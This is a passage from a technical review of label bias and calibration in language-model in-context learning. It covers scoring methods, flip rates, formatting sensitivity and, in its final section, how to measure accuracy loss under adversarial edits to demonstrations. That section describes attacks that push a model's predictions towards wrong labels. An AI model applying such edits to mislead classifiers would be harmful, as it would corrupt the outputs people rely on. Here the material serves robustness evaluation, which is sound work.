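Adding demonstrations doesn't reliably remove label bias, so calibration may still matter for longer prompts. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, calibration helped Llama 2 much less with eight demonstrations than with none, which suggests that they had already reduced the bias. But Reif and Schwartz found little or no reduction in RSD between eight and sixteen demonstrations. Guo and Yuan found that adding demonstrations slowly rebalanced Llama-3's answers when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", while Qwen3.5 still answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time with up to 30 demonstrations.

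Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested how far demonstrations can override what a model learned in training. They swapped the labels, so that positive reviews had the label "negative" and vice versa, and added as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. The models learned the swapped labels to some extent, but their predictions levelled off at lower certainty than with the normal labels. Instructions explaining the swap helped at first but gave no advantage in long prompts. The models still preferred certain pairings of text and label. Subtracting an offset would not remove this preference because, unlike a general bias towards one label, it depends on the text.

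Their method can also track bias as the prompt grows, with little compute. A conventional left-to-right model computes a prediction for every position in the prompt, including the positions of the demonstration labels, so one pass through a prompt with 30 demonstrations gives predictions after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 29 of them. Averaging these over many random sets of demonstrations shows whether the predicted label shares approach the true ones.

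### Scored labels and generated answers

Calibration corrects predictions made from the probabilities of the label words, but a deployed system may read the answer from generated text, and the two answers can differ. Guo and Yuan compared the two methods in 1,502 conditions. The share of positive predictions differed by less than 10 percentage points in 88% of conditions and by less than 30 points in 95%.

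In some cases, a model's generated answers differ greatly from its label-word scores. With the labels "true" and "false", the chat-tuned LLaDA generated "true" for 69% to 99% of inputs, while scoring the label words gave 65% to 94% accuracy. Two other diffusion models never generated any of the four label words in the news task when given twelve or more demonstrations, although they still assigned those words probabilities. Contextual calibration cleanly fixed only 4 of 96 conditions when Guo and Yuan applied it inside the text-generation process of three diffusion models.

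Errors in reading the output can also look like model bias. In one of Guo and Yuan's conditions, LLaDA wrote "ancient" for all 200 inputs, but a parser that compared only the first token recorded no "ancient" answers because LLaDA's tokenizer splits the word into two tokens. Similarly, Patel and colleagues' first parser treated Mistral-Small's output as an error when the model wrote extra text before its structured answer.

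Scoring only a label's first token can still work if no two labels share it. Kossen and colleagues scored "subjective" by its first token, "subject", and found that after one demonstration the model gave the remainder, "ive", a probability of 0.9998. Before relying on calibrated scores, an experimenter should classify a sample of inputs by first token and by full label, then count how many inputs get the same label from both methods. Comparing only the share of inputs assigned to each label is not enough, since both methods could label half the inputs Positive but choose different halves.

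### When the interface returns only text

Without access to probabilities, an experimenter can still calculate predicted shares, recall and RSD, because these need only the predicted labels. Correcting the bias is harder. *RBCorr* (2026), a paper on correcting response bias, suggests estimating the bias by sampling answers at a high temperature, but warns that this may be less precise.

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature $T$, the log-odds between two label words are divided by $T$, so raising $T$ makes unlikely labels appear more often. Suppose the model gives Positive log-odds of 4 on a dummy input, which is a probability of 98.2%. At a temperature of 1, there is a 16% chance that 100 samples contain no Negative answers, which would make the estimated prior for Negative zero. At a temperature of 2, the log-odds fall to 2, and about 12 of the 100 answers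 should be Negative. The experimenter converts the observed shares to log-odds and multiplies by 2 to estimate the original value. Because of random variation, the estimate would still typically fall between about 3.5 and 4.7. The calculation assumes that each label is a single token and that the interface doesn't exclude unlikely tokens.

Applying the correction takes even more calls, because the experimenter must also estimate the probabilities for each real input. At 100 samples each, a test set of 1,000 inputs needs 100,000 calls for one prompt. An option that needs fewer calls is to change the prompt, for example by trying other label words or retrieving similar labelled examples, and compare the predicted shares and recall before and after. Retrieval improved F1 on all four log datasets for Claude Haiku 4.5, although on OpenStack the model still labelled only 17.3% of incidents as anomalies.

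## Measuring sensitivity to wording and order with and without calibration

Calibration usually brings the accuracies of different prompts closer together, but it can also raise the flip rate, which is how often individual predictions change when the prompt changes. Published results therefore seem to conflict, but both effects can occur in the same model because label bias affects the spread of accuracy and the flip rate differently.

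### How calibration changes the spread of accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested contextual calibration with 15 prompt formats for SST-2, keeping the demonstrations fixed. The formats included questions and answers, conversations, imitation web pages and different label words. Calibration raised average and worst-case accuracy on SST-2 and on three fact-recall tasks with 15 formats each, but Zhao and colleagues report a narrower spread across formats only for SST-2.

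They also measured how much accuracy varied across five random sets of demonstrations. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | GPT-3 2.7B, uncalibrated | GPT-3 2.7B, calibrated | GPT-3 175B, uncalibrated | GPT-3 175B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.3 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| TREC | 11.5 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| CB | 11.9 | 4.7 | 19.4 | 6.7 |
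| RTE | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| SST-2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DBPedia | 12.8 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 9.4 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

Across one, four and eight demonstrations, calibration lowered the standard deviation in 16 of 18 comparisons for the 175-billion-parameter model, but in only 8 of 18 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Small differences in standard deviation are weak evidence, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is typically off by about a third.

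A narrow spread can mean that accuracy is consistently poor. On RTE, the smaller model's uncalibrated accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, but it averaged 44.0%, which is worse than guessing. Calibration raised the average to 54.5% and the standard deviation to 4.7 points.

Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests of batch calibration on RTE with PaLM 2. After calibration, accuracy varied little with the choice or order of demonstrations. Batch calibration also improved accuracy across ten templates, although a good template still helped. It recovered most of the accuracy lost when pairs of emoji replaced the label words. These tests used only RTE, but the main results cover 13 datasets and include standard deviations across five choices of demonstrations. With calibration, the average standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 1.5 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S, but only from 2.2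 to 2.1 for the larger PaLM 2-L, whose standard deviation rose on six datasets.

Other methods may reduce the spread more than calibration does. *Mind Your Format* (2024) compared ordinary scoring, calibration and the channel method, which scores how likely the input text is given each label. With two demonstrations, calibration most often had the highest average accuracy, but its accuracy varied more across templates than the channel method's. Some templates worked about as well with ordinary scoring as with calibration or the channel method.

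### What remains when the order changes

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the failing orders produced very unbalanced predictions, which suggests that label bias was a large part of the problem. Calibrating the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

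They proposed choosing a good order instead of correcting a bad one. The procedure needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations:

1. Have the model generate new examples from prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Keep the texts and discard the generated labels.
2. Classify these texts with each order and record $p_v$, the share of predictions that go to each label $v$.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, and choose the orders with the highest values.

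Entropy is highest when the predictions are evenly split. With two labels, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 split has 0.33. On SST-2, selecting orders this way raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8% and lowered its standard deviation from 10.8 to 3.9 points.

The selection has to be repeated for each model. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The 24 orders' scores with GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B had a correlation of only 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) also found that order has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to identify.

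### Flip rates before and after calibration

Chen and colleagues measured how often individual predictions changed. They used GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, on ten datasets covering sentiment, emotion, topics and question answering. Each prompt had an instruction and four demonstrations, and they averaged the results over five random sets of demonstrations. They changed the prompts in three ways:

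- **Human-written instructions.** They replaced the instruction with others that people had written for the same task, about seven per task.
- **Automatic changes.** They made ten versions of each instruction by randomly deleting 20% of its tokens and ten more with a paraphrasing model.
- **Reordering.** They changed the order of the demonstrations.

For each change, they calculated the flip rate without calibration, with contextual calibration, and with prototypical calibration fitted to 1,000 unlabelled texts. The average flip rates, in percent, were:

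| Change to the prompt | GPT-J, uncalibrated | GPT-J, contextual | GPT-J, prototypical | GPT-Neo, uncalibrated | GPT-Neo, contextual | GPT-Neo, prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written instructions | 29 | 37 | 43 | 31 | 45 | 50 |
| Automatic changes | 12 | 16 | 33 | 12 | 19 | 37 |
| Reordering | 18 | 23 | 32 | 21 | 27 | 38 |

Both calibration methods increased the average flip rate for every model and type of change. Chen and colleagues report that prototypical calibration raised it by 99.0% overall and to as much as 2.8 times the uncalibrated rate, though the rounded averages in the table give about 89% and 3.1 times. Contextual calibration raised it much less, by about 36% overall.

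They conclude that earlier studies may have greatly underestimated prompt sensitivity, because a model with a strong label bias appears stable. The rates for human-written instructions are high, but not every flip is a mistake. One instruction might ask whether a review is positive and another whether the reviewer would recommend the product, and a reader could reasonably answer these differently.

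After calibration, inputs whose labels flipped more often were also more likely to be misclassified. The average correlation between an input's flip rate and the accuracy of its prediction ranged from −0.28 to −0.40, depending on the model and the type of change. The strongest individual correlation was −0.82, for GPT-J on DBPedia when the order changed. These correlations do not show that instability causes errors, because difficult inputs may be both less stable and more often misclassified.

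The correlation can still be useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Chen and colleagues had the models abstain on inputs with high flip rates and measured F1 on the remaining inputs, averaged over different abstention rates. With human-written instructions, this beat abstaining on low-confidence predictions by 4.1 points for GPT-J and 5.0 points for GPT-Neo. The method requires an additional model call for every alternative prompt.

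GPT-J and GPT-Neo date from 2021 and are small by current standards, so the percentages should not be applied to recent models. But label bias can distort a flip rate in the same way in a model of any age or size.

### Shared and opposed biases

Suppose a test set has four positive and four negative reviews. After calibration, prompts A and B each misclassify one positive and one negative review, and no review is wrong under both. Each prompt classifies six of the eight reviews correctly, but their predictions differ on four, a flip rate of 50%.

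Before calibration, the result depends on the bias of each prompt. If every bias is strong enough to decide all the predictions, the possibilities include:

| Bias before calibration | Accuracy of A and B, uncalibrated | Flip rate, uncalibrated | Accuracy of A and B, calibrated | Flip rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both toward Positive | 50%, 50% | 0% | 75%, 75% | 50% |
| A toward Positive, B toward Negative | 50%, 50% | 100% | 75%, 75% | 50% |
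| A unbiased, B toward Positive | 75%, 50% | 50% | 75%, 75% | 50% |

When both prompts push every prediction to Positive, the flip rate is zero and calibration can only raise it. When one pushes every prediction to Positive and the other to Negative, the flip rate is 100% even though both prompts score 50%, and calibration lowers it. When only prompt B is biased, calibration closes a 25-point gap in accuracy without changing the flip rate. So a narrower spread of accuracy can come with a higher, lower or unchanged flip rate.

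The two measures do constrain each other. With two labels, predictions under two prompts differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the prompts have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, then

$$|a_1 - a_2| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(a_1 + a_2,\; 2 - a_1 - a_2)$$

Two prompts that each score 50% can have any flip rate from 0% to 100%, but two that each score 95% can have a flip rate of at most 10%. The flip rate must also be at least as large as the difference in accuracy. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, reversing the order of two demonstrations changed accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, so at least 37.2% of the predictions must have changed. This lower limit still holds with more than two labels, but the flip rate can be higher because a prediction can change from one wrong label to another.

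If changing the prompt altered only the offset $b(C)$ in the log-odds, removing the offsets exactly would eliminate all flips, because every input would get the same label under both prompts. So if the flip rate rises after calibration, either the prompt also affects how the model weighs the evidence, or the correction has added errors.

The results for individual datasets go in both directions. For GPT-J with human-written instructions, Chen and colleagues report these flip rates, in percent:

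| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1 | 52 | 45 |
| CARER (emotions) | 24 | 35 | 63 |
| DBPedia (topics) | 37 | 42 | 64 |
| AG News (topics) | 46 | 43 | 34 |
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 21 | 19 | 10 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews (sentiment) | 20 | 21 | 14 |

WikiQA looks like a case of shared bias, since the model almost never changed its answer before calibration. We would expect the decreases for AG News and Amazon reviews if different instructions pushed predictions toward different labels. Both explanations are inferences, because Chen and colleagues do not report the share of predictions for each label under each prompt.

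Shared bias can also narrow the spread of accuracy. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the uncalibrated PaLM 2-L scored 51.4% on it, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across demonstrations. Batch calibration raised accuracy to 64.8% and the standard deviation to 8.6 points. The uncalibrated model was more consistent because it was close to chance with every set of demonstrations.

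### Comparing flips with chance

A flip rate is easier to interpret next to the rate that would occur by chance. If prompt 1 gives label $k$ to a share $p_k$ of the inputs and prompt 2 gives it to a share $q_k$, unrelated predictions with these shares would differ at a rate of $1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the observed rate with this one:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate}}{1 - \sum_k p_k q_k}$$

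A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two prompts each label 95% of reviews Positive and differ on 8% of them. They would differ on 9.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Two other prompts that split their predictions evenly between the two labels and differ on 20% of reviews have a kappa of 0.60. The first pair has the lower flip rate, but its agreement is only slightly above chance. If both prompts give the same single label to every input, the chance rate is zero and kappa is undefined, so we cannot tell from the data whether the prompts would agree without the bias.

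The calibrated flip rates on WikiQA, 45% and 52%, are close to the 50% expected if predictions were unrelated and split evenly between two labels. After prototypical calibration, flips on this dataset had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Calibration may have exposed predictions that contain little information about the input. In that case, a high flip rate mostly shows that the model cannot do the task with these prompts.

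### Flips caused by refitting

One objection to Chen and colleagues' conclusion is that calibration may cause some of the flips it appears to reveal. Each prompt gets its own correction, which has some error. Suppose two rewordings have the same true label prior, 0.66 for Positive, but the experimenter estimates it as 0.62 for one and 0.70 for the other. Any input with a Positive probability between these estimates gets a different label under the two prompts, even if the model's output is identical.

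This effect can be large. When Zhao and colleagues varied only the dummy input on SST-2, the best and worst inputs gave accuracies 10.3 points apart, so at least 10.3% of the predictions differed between the two.

Prototypical calibration is probably more vulnerable, because it estimates many more parameters. For GPT-J with automatic changes to the instruction, the flip rate on DBPedia was 14% uncalibrated, 17% with contextual calibration and 54% with prototypical calibration. On Yahoo questions, which also involve many topics, the corresponding rates were 18%, 14% and 57%. Chen and colleagues fitted the 1,679 parameters of the DBPedia mixture model to only 1,000 texts. Unstable clusters may explain much of the increase on datasets with many topics.

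The smaller increase with contextual calibration may not be accurate either. Guo and Yuan found that this method often leaves predictions one-sided, which may hide some sensitivity. Even the jump on WikiQA is ambiguous, because a tiny error in the threshold can change many labels if most inputs have nearly the same score. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that label bias can make the uncalibrated flip rate misleading, but not how large the corrected rate should be.

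An experimenter can check for refitting errors with the following control:

1. Choose one prompt and estimate its correction several times, changing only what would normally vary, such as the sample of unlabelled texts, the dummy inputs or the random starting points.
2. Apply each correction to the same saved label probabilities and calculate the flip rate between pairs of corrections. Since the prompt never changes, all of these flips come from refitting.
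3. Repeat this for a few other prompts, because some may have less stable estimates.
4. Compare the result with the flip rate between different prompts, each with its own correction.

The objection does not matter much if refitting alone changes 2% of predictions and rewording changes 43%, but it does if refitting alone changes 30%. Subtracting the refitting rate from the rewording rate would not give the true sensitivity, because a refitting error can cancel a changed prediction as well as cause one. It is better to use more data for the estimate, or a simpler method, until the refitting rate is small.

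Another control applies the same correction to every prompt. With two labels, the experimenter averages the estimated offsets and subtracts this average from all the log-odds. Every prompt then has the same threshold, so differences between separately estimated thresholds can't cause flips. In the example where both prompts favoured Positive, a common correction would raise the flip rate from 0% to 50%, which shows that the bias was hiding real differences. Separate calibration is still needed alongside this control, because a common correction doesn't remove biases that favour different labels in different prompts.

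Neither control needs many extra model calls if the experimenter saves the label probabilities. Using the same unlabelled texts for every prompt also helps, because an unusual sample will then tend to shift all the thresholds in the same direction, which causes fewer spurious flips than independent errors would.

### Sensitivity to formatting

Changes in punctuation and spacing provide a cleaner test than new instructions, because they should not change the prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a set of rules for generating equivalent formats. The rules keep the words the same but vary capitalization, spacing, the separators between fields and the numbering of options. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE … ANSWER …". The researchers kept the choice and order of the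 demonstrations fixed.

Sclar et al. tested several sizes of LLaMA 2 and two versions of Falcon 7B on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task. The median spread, or accuracy gap between a task's best and worst formats, was 7.5 percentage points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. It reached 76 points with LLaMA 2 13B and, in a wider search over 320 formats, 87.6 points with LLaMA 2 70B. In one task with LLaMA 2 7B, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

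Formatting can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA 2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least two points with one format, the other model won by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Testing both models with the same arbitrary format therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

These figures don't show how much of the spread comes from label bias. Sclar and colleagues took the option with the highest uncalibrated probability as the model's answer, so the spread includes differences in both label bias and how well the model does the task. A calibrated comparison on the same formats would separate the two.

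The spread also depends on how many formats are tried, since a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme. Going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Two published spreads are therefore comparable only if they were measured on a similar number of prompts. The standard deviation and the average pairwise flip rate don't grow this way as prompts are added.

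Testing hundreds of formats in full takes a lot of compute, so Sclar and colleagues search for only the best and worst ones. Their method tests formats on small batches of inputs and gives more evaluations to those that look likely to be the best, then does the same for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 model evaluations, the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when they divided the evaluations equally among the formats.

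If such a search uses batch calibration with just 20 inputs per batch, the estimated prior will be noisy, and searching for extreme accuracies will tend to select the formats with the worst estimates. It would be safer to recalibrate the selected formats on the full test set before reporting the spread.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring method

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they compared two scoring methods. One used the log-likelihood of each option. In the other, the model wrote an answer and a second model judged whether it matched the reference.

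For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy with log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points with the judge, but this is impossible with 12 templates and such a small standard deviation, so it is probably a misprint for 1.7. Scoring with the judge also made model rankings more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

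The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, where the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. On MATH, where a careful program checked whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent, rankings were about equally stable with the program and with the judge. The problem is therefore scoring that marks correct answers wrong, not automatic scoring in general.

A mismatch between the templates and the scoring could explain much of the result for Gemma. Four of the 12 multiple-choice templates number the options, while the other eight use letters. If all 12 were scored by letter, accuracy on the numbered templates would be close to chance, which is 25% with four options. Four templates at 25% and eight at 90% would have a standard deviation of about 31 points, close to the 28 reported. Hua and colleagues don't report accuracy for each template, so this is a guess.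 Calibration could not correct such a mismatch, because the scores would be for the wrong tokens.

Their experiment also has no calibrated log-likelihood condition. It changes both the source of the answer and the grading method, so it cannot show how much of the improvement calibration alone would have achieved. One could measure this by saving the option probabilities and generated answers for the same prompts, then comparing uncalibrated scores, calibrated scores and generated answers. If calibration removes most of the excess spread, label bias was the main cause. If only the generated answers are stable, the scoring method probably caused the spread.

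Here too, individual answers can change between templates even when accuracy is stable. As a check on the judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was correct depended on the template for 27% of questions overall, 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's accuracy hardly varied, and 48% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These percentages are not pairwise flip rates, since they include any question with even one different result among the 12, but they still show that gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the average.

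Scoring generated text can also increase sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues made single changes to a format, such as replacing a separator, and measured how many changed accuracy by at least 5 points. The share was 11% when they ranked the options by probability and 24% when the generated text had to begin with the expected answer.

Newer work confirms that the choice of scoring method matters but does not show that one is best. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by option probability and 45.7% from generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compared asking models a question with ranking complete statements by their likelihood. Their results diverged systematically with model size and post-training, so a scoring effect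 measured in one model may not be the same size in another.

The wording of the answers matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four models of 70 to 120 billion parameters with five demonstrations. With ordinary likelihood scoring, the models' ARC-Challenge results differed by 3.0 to 7.3 points between English and Spanish. Scoring several paraphrases of each answer and using the best one reduced the gap, which suggests that part of it came from phrasing.

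A judge model can introduce prompt sensitivity. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and compared the model rankings. When the task was to decide whether answers to SQuAD v2 questions were correct, GPT-4o's rank varied from first to third and a Qwen model's from first to fourth. On MT-Bench, which evaluates dialogue, the rankings did not change. Anyone using a judge to measure prompt sensitivity should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed within each grading run and repeat the grading with a few alternative judge prompts. Classification with a short list of labels usually doesn't need a judge, because a program can compare each answer with the list and count those that match no label.

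## Measuring accuracy loss under attack from a calibrated baseline

Label bias can make a model look more or less robust to attack than it is. When an adversary edits the input, a strong preference for one label can keep predictions from changing, which makes a poor classifier look robust. When an adversary edits the demonstrations, the attack may change only that preference, which makes the model seem to have lost an ability it still has. A calibrated baseline, meaning the same model and prompt with label bias corrected, helps distinguish these effects from real robustness and real loss of ability.

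### How bias hides the effect of an attack

In a hypothetical test set of ten reviews, a classifier without label bias gives the five positive reviews log-odds for Positive of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the five negative ones −0.5, −1, −1.5, −2 and −2.5, so it gets all ten right. An adversary then edits each review, which moves its score 1.2 towards the wrong label. The two positive reviews that were closest to zero now score −0.7 and −0.2, and the two negative ones that were closest to zero score 0.7 and 0.2. These four are now misclassified, so accuracy falls to 60% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%.

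Now suppose the prompt adds a bias of +1.1 to every score, so that a review with no evidence either way gets a 75% probability of being Positive. The classifier mislabels the two weakest negative reviews even without an attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. The attack flips two other negative reviews but no positive ones, because the weakest positive review still scores 0.4 afterwards. Accuracy falls to 60%, and the ASR is two out of eight, or 25%. With a bias of +3, the classifier labels every review Positive both before and after the attack.

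| Bias | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Points lost | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 40 | 40% |
| +1.1 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% |
| +3 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The most biased classifier looks the most robust when measured by points lost or by ASR, although it gives every review the same label. Subtracting the bias from the scores makes all three rows identical to the first. The three classifiers' scores contain the same evidence about each review, and the attack weakens that evidence equally in all three.

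To see where the difference comes from, let $z_i$ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin of a prediction is then

$$m_i = z_i \, (e(x_i) + b)$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the evidence and $b$ the bias. A prediction is correct when its margin is above zero, and an attack of strength $\delta$ flips it when the margin is also below $\delta$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : 0 < m_i < \delta\}}{\#\{i : m_i > 0\}}$$

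A bias towards Positive widens the margin of every positive review. It also narrows the margin of every negative review, but reviews whose margins fall below zero are not counted, because the classifier already gets them wrong.

An experimenter can separate these two effects by comparing the calibrated and uncalibrated classifiers on the inputs that both classify correctly before the attack. With a bias of +1.1, there are eight such reviews, and the attack flips two of them for each classifier. The whole difference in ASR comes from the other two reviews, which the uncalibrated classifier got wrong before the attack. With a bias of +3, both classifiers initially get the five positive reviews right. The attack flips two of these for the calibrated classifier and none for the uncalibrated one, so the uncalibrated classifier's wider margins do matter here.

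### When an attack changes only the bias

Suppose the adversary edits the demonstrations instead of the reviews, and the only effect is to add 3 to every score. The unbiased classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, a larger loss than the attack on the reviews caused. The scores still separate the classes perfectly, because the lowest positive review now scores 3.5 and the highest negative one 2.5. If the experimenter re-estimates the label prior on the attacked prompt and subtracts the offset of 3, accuracy returns to 100%.

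Anyone who uses the attacked prompt without recalibrating still loses accuracy, including someone who keeps a correction estimated on the original demonstrations. But this loss doesn't show that the edited demonstrations stopped the model from telling good reviews from bad ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same division in terms of probabilities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Pos} \mid x, C)}{P(\text{Neg} \mid x, C)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{Pos}, C)}{P(x \mid \text{Neg}, C)} + \log \frac{P(\text{Pos} \mid C)}{P(\text{Neg} \mid C)}$$

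The first term on the right depends on the input, and the second depends only on the prompt. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) argues that errors with ordinary prompts come mainly from the second term, while the model's estimate of the first is good. Correcting only the second term raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points in experiments with 12 classification tasks and 12 models. Because those experiments concern ordinary variation in prompts, they suggest that a shifted prior could plausibly explain some attack results, but they do not show that adversarial demonstrations work by shifting the prior.

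### Splitting a loss into two parts

The division suggests a measurement with three accuracies, all on the same inputs:

- $a_0$ is the accuracy before the attack, with a correction estimated on the clean prompt.
- $a_1$ is the accuracy under attack, with the same correction.
- $a_2$ is the accuracy under attack, with a new correction estimated on the attacked prompt.

The total loss then splits into two parts:

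$$a_0 - a_1 = \underbrace{(a_2 - a_1)}_{\text{shifted prior}} + \underbrace{(a_0 - a_2)}_{\text{lost discrimination}}$$

The first part is what recalibration recovers. The second is what remains lost because the scores no longer separate the classes as well. For the ten reviews, with exact corrections, the results are:

| Effect of the attack | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Shifted prior | Lost discrimination | AUC under attack |
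|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves each score 1.2 towards the wrong label | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 40 | 0.76 |
| Adds 3 to every score | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Does both | 100% | 50% | 60% | 10 | 40 | 0.76 |

The last two attacks cause the same drop in accuracy, but recalibration reverses one drop completely and recovers only 10 points of the other. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) provides a second check that does not depend on any calibration method. A constant shift in the scores does not change AUC, so a fall in AUC suggests that the model has become worse at separating the classes.

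The split shows how much of the lost accuracy recalibration can recover, not how much each effect would have lowered accuracy alone. In the third row, the shift alone would have lowered accuracy by 50 points and the damage to the evidence alone by 40, but together they lowered it by only 50, because a prediction that either effect would have made wrong counts as one error.

A poor estimate of the prior also distorts the split, because any shift that recalibration fails to remove looks like lost discrimination. This is a serious problem with contextual calibration, which often failed to restore balance in Guo and Yuan's experiments, especially with the diffusion models. If $a_2$ is low while AUC has barely changed, the recalibration has probably failed and the experimenter should try another method.

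Choosing the threshold with the test labels causes the opposite error. After the attack on the ten reviews, the threshold that best fits their labels gives 70% accuracy instead of 60%, although the attack caused no overall shift. The extra 10 points come from fitting the threshold to those particular reviews. The experimenter should therefore estimate the correction without the labels used to measure accuracy.

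### Attacks tailored to each input

Wang and colleagues measured how far edited demonstrations could reduce accuracy on four classification datasets. They changed characters and words in the demonstration texts but left the demonstration labels and the test input unchanged. They used prompt templates from Zhao and colleagues but predicted from uncalibrated label scores.

With eight demonstrations, their results on SST-2 were as follows for two prompt templates:

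| Model | Clean, first template | Attacked | ASR | Clean, second template | Attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 62.6 | 11.2 | 82.15 | 49.8 | 2.0 | 95.92 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.2 | 40.2 | 56.42 | 75.6 | 9.8 | 87.05 |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.8 | 27.4 | 67.08 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 93.87 |

The high ASRs support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack works reliably with different templates, but they do not measure how much ability the models lost. With the second template, GPT2-XL did no better before the attack than a classifier that always gives the same label. Its ASR of 95.92% is calculated only on the half of the inputs that it got right before the attack.

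The choice of measure also changes which template looks worse. All three models have a higher ASR with the second template, but only LLaMA also lost more accuracy with it. GPT2-XL lost 51.4 points with the first template and 47.8 with the second, and Vicuna lost 55.4 and 52.4. A calibrated baseline would show whether the second template gives the models less usable evidence or just a stronger bias.

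In the ten-review example, the ASR was zero at a clean accuracy of 50%, but here it is nearly 96% at the same clean accuracy. This may be because an adversary who edits the demonstrations can change the bias itself. A strong preference for Positive protects correct Positive predictions from small changes to the reviews, but not from a change to the prompt that reverses the preference. So an uncalibrated baseline can understate the effect of one attack and overstate that of another on the same model.

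An attacked accuracy of 2% could result from shifts in bias alone, without the model mistaking positive reviews for negative ones and vice versa. Wang and colleagues made a separate attacked prompt for each test input, using the input's correct label. An adversary who knows the label can push the bias towards the wrong one each time. In the ten-review example, subtracting 3 from every positive review's score and adding 3 to every negative one's would reduce accuracy to zero. The model could still rank all ten reviews perfectly under each attacked prompt, and recalibrating each prompt exactly would restore every prediction.

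An adversary who has to use the same attacked prompt for every input cannot do this. A single shift pushes all predictions towards the same label, so on a balanced two-class test it will not take accuracy much below 50% if the scores rank the inputs better than chance. Wang and colleagues also tested shared prompts on LLaMA-7B. They prepared each attacked prompt using 15 inputs and then measured accuracy on others. These are the results with eight demonstrations:

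| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Shared attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 93.65 | 55.30 |
| RTE | 2 | 63.89 | 57.72 |
| TREC | 6 | 59.40 | 29.65 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 78.55 | 21.74 |

On SST-2, accuracy was also close to 55% with one and four demonstrations. A large shift towards one label would produce about this accuracy, but so would losing most of the ability to distinguish the classes. On RTE, where the clean accuracy was already low, even a large shift would have little effect, because moving the threshold hardly changes the accuracy of a classifier that is close to chance at every threshold.

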